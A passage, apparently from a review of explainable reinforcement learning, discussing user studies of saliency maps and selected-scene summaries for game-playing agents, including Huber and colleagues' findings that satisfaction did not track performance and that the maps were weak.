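People's satisfaction did not closely match their performance. After the strategy task, they were more satisfied with selected scenes, which had also helped them. After choosing between agents, the groups' ratings did not differ significantly, although selected scenes without maps had led to significantly better choices. Satisfaction ratings alone would not have shown this benefit. Maps did not significantly raise satisfaction in either task.

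The weak results could be due to the particular maps tested rather than to maps in general. Huber and colleagues randomised the network's weights and found that the maps did not depend enough on its last layers, which turn detected features into a value for each action. The maps therefore distinguished poorly between actions. They also changed quickly during the videos, and fewer than a third of the participants' justifications in the strategy task mentioned them.

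Earlier studies of saliency maps for game-playing agents also had mixed results. Iyer and colleagues found that people could match object saliency maps to the right game scenes, but that plain screenshots were just as helpful for predicting what their Pac-Man agent would do. Greydanus and colleagues reported that their blur maps improved non-experts' reasoning about Atari agents. These studies don't contradict each other, because they used different agents and tasks, but they give little evidence that maps generally let people predict an agent's next move.

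People may also need training to read a map correctly. In pilot tests by Huber and colleagues, some participants preferred an agent whose highlights were spread across the screen because they thought it was considering more information, even though it had not yet learned what was important. In the main study, 17 people with advanced AI experience completed the choice between agents, and those who saw maps did better than those who did not. Each group had only four or five of these people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.
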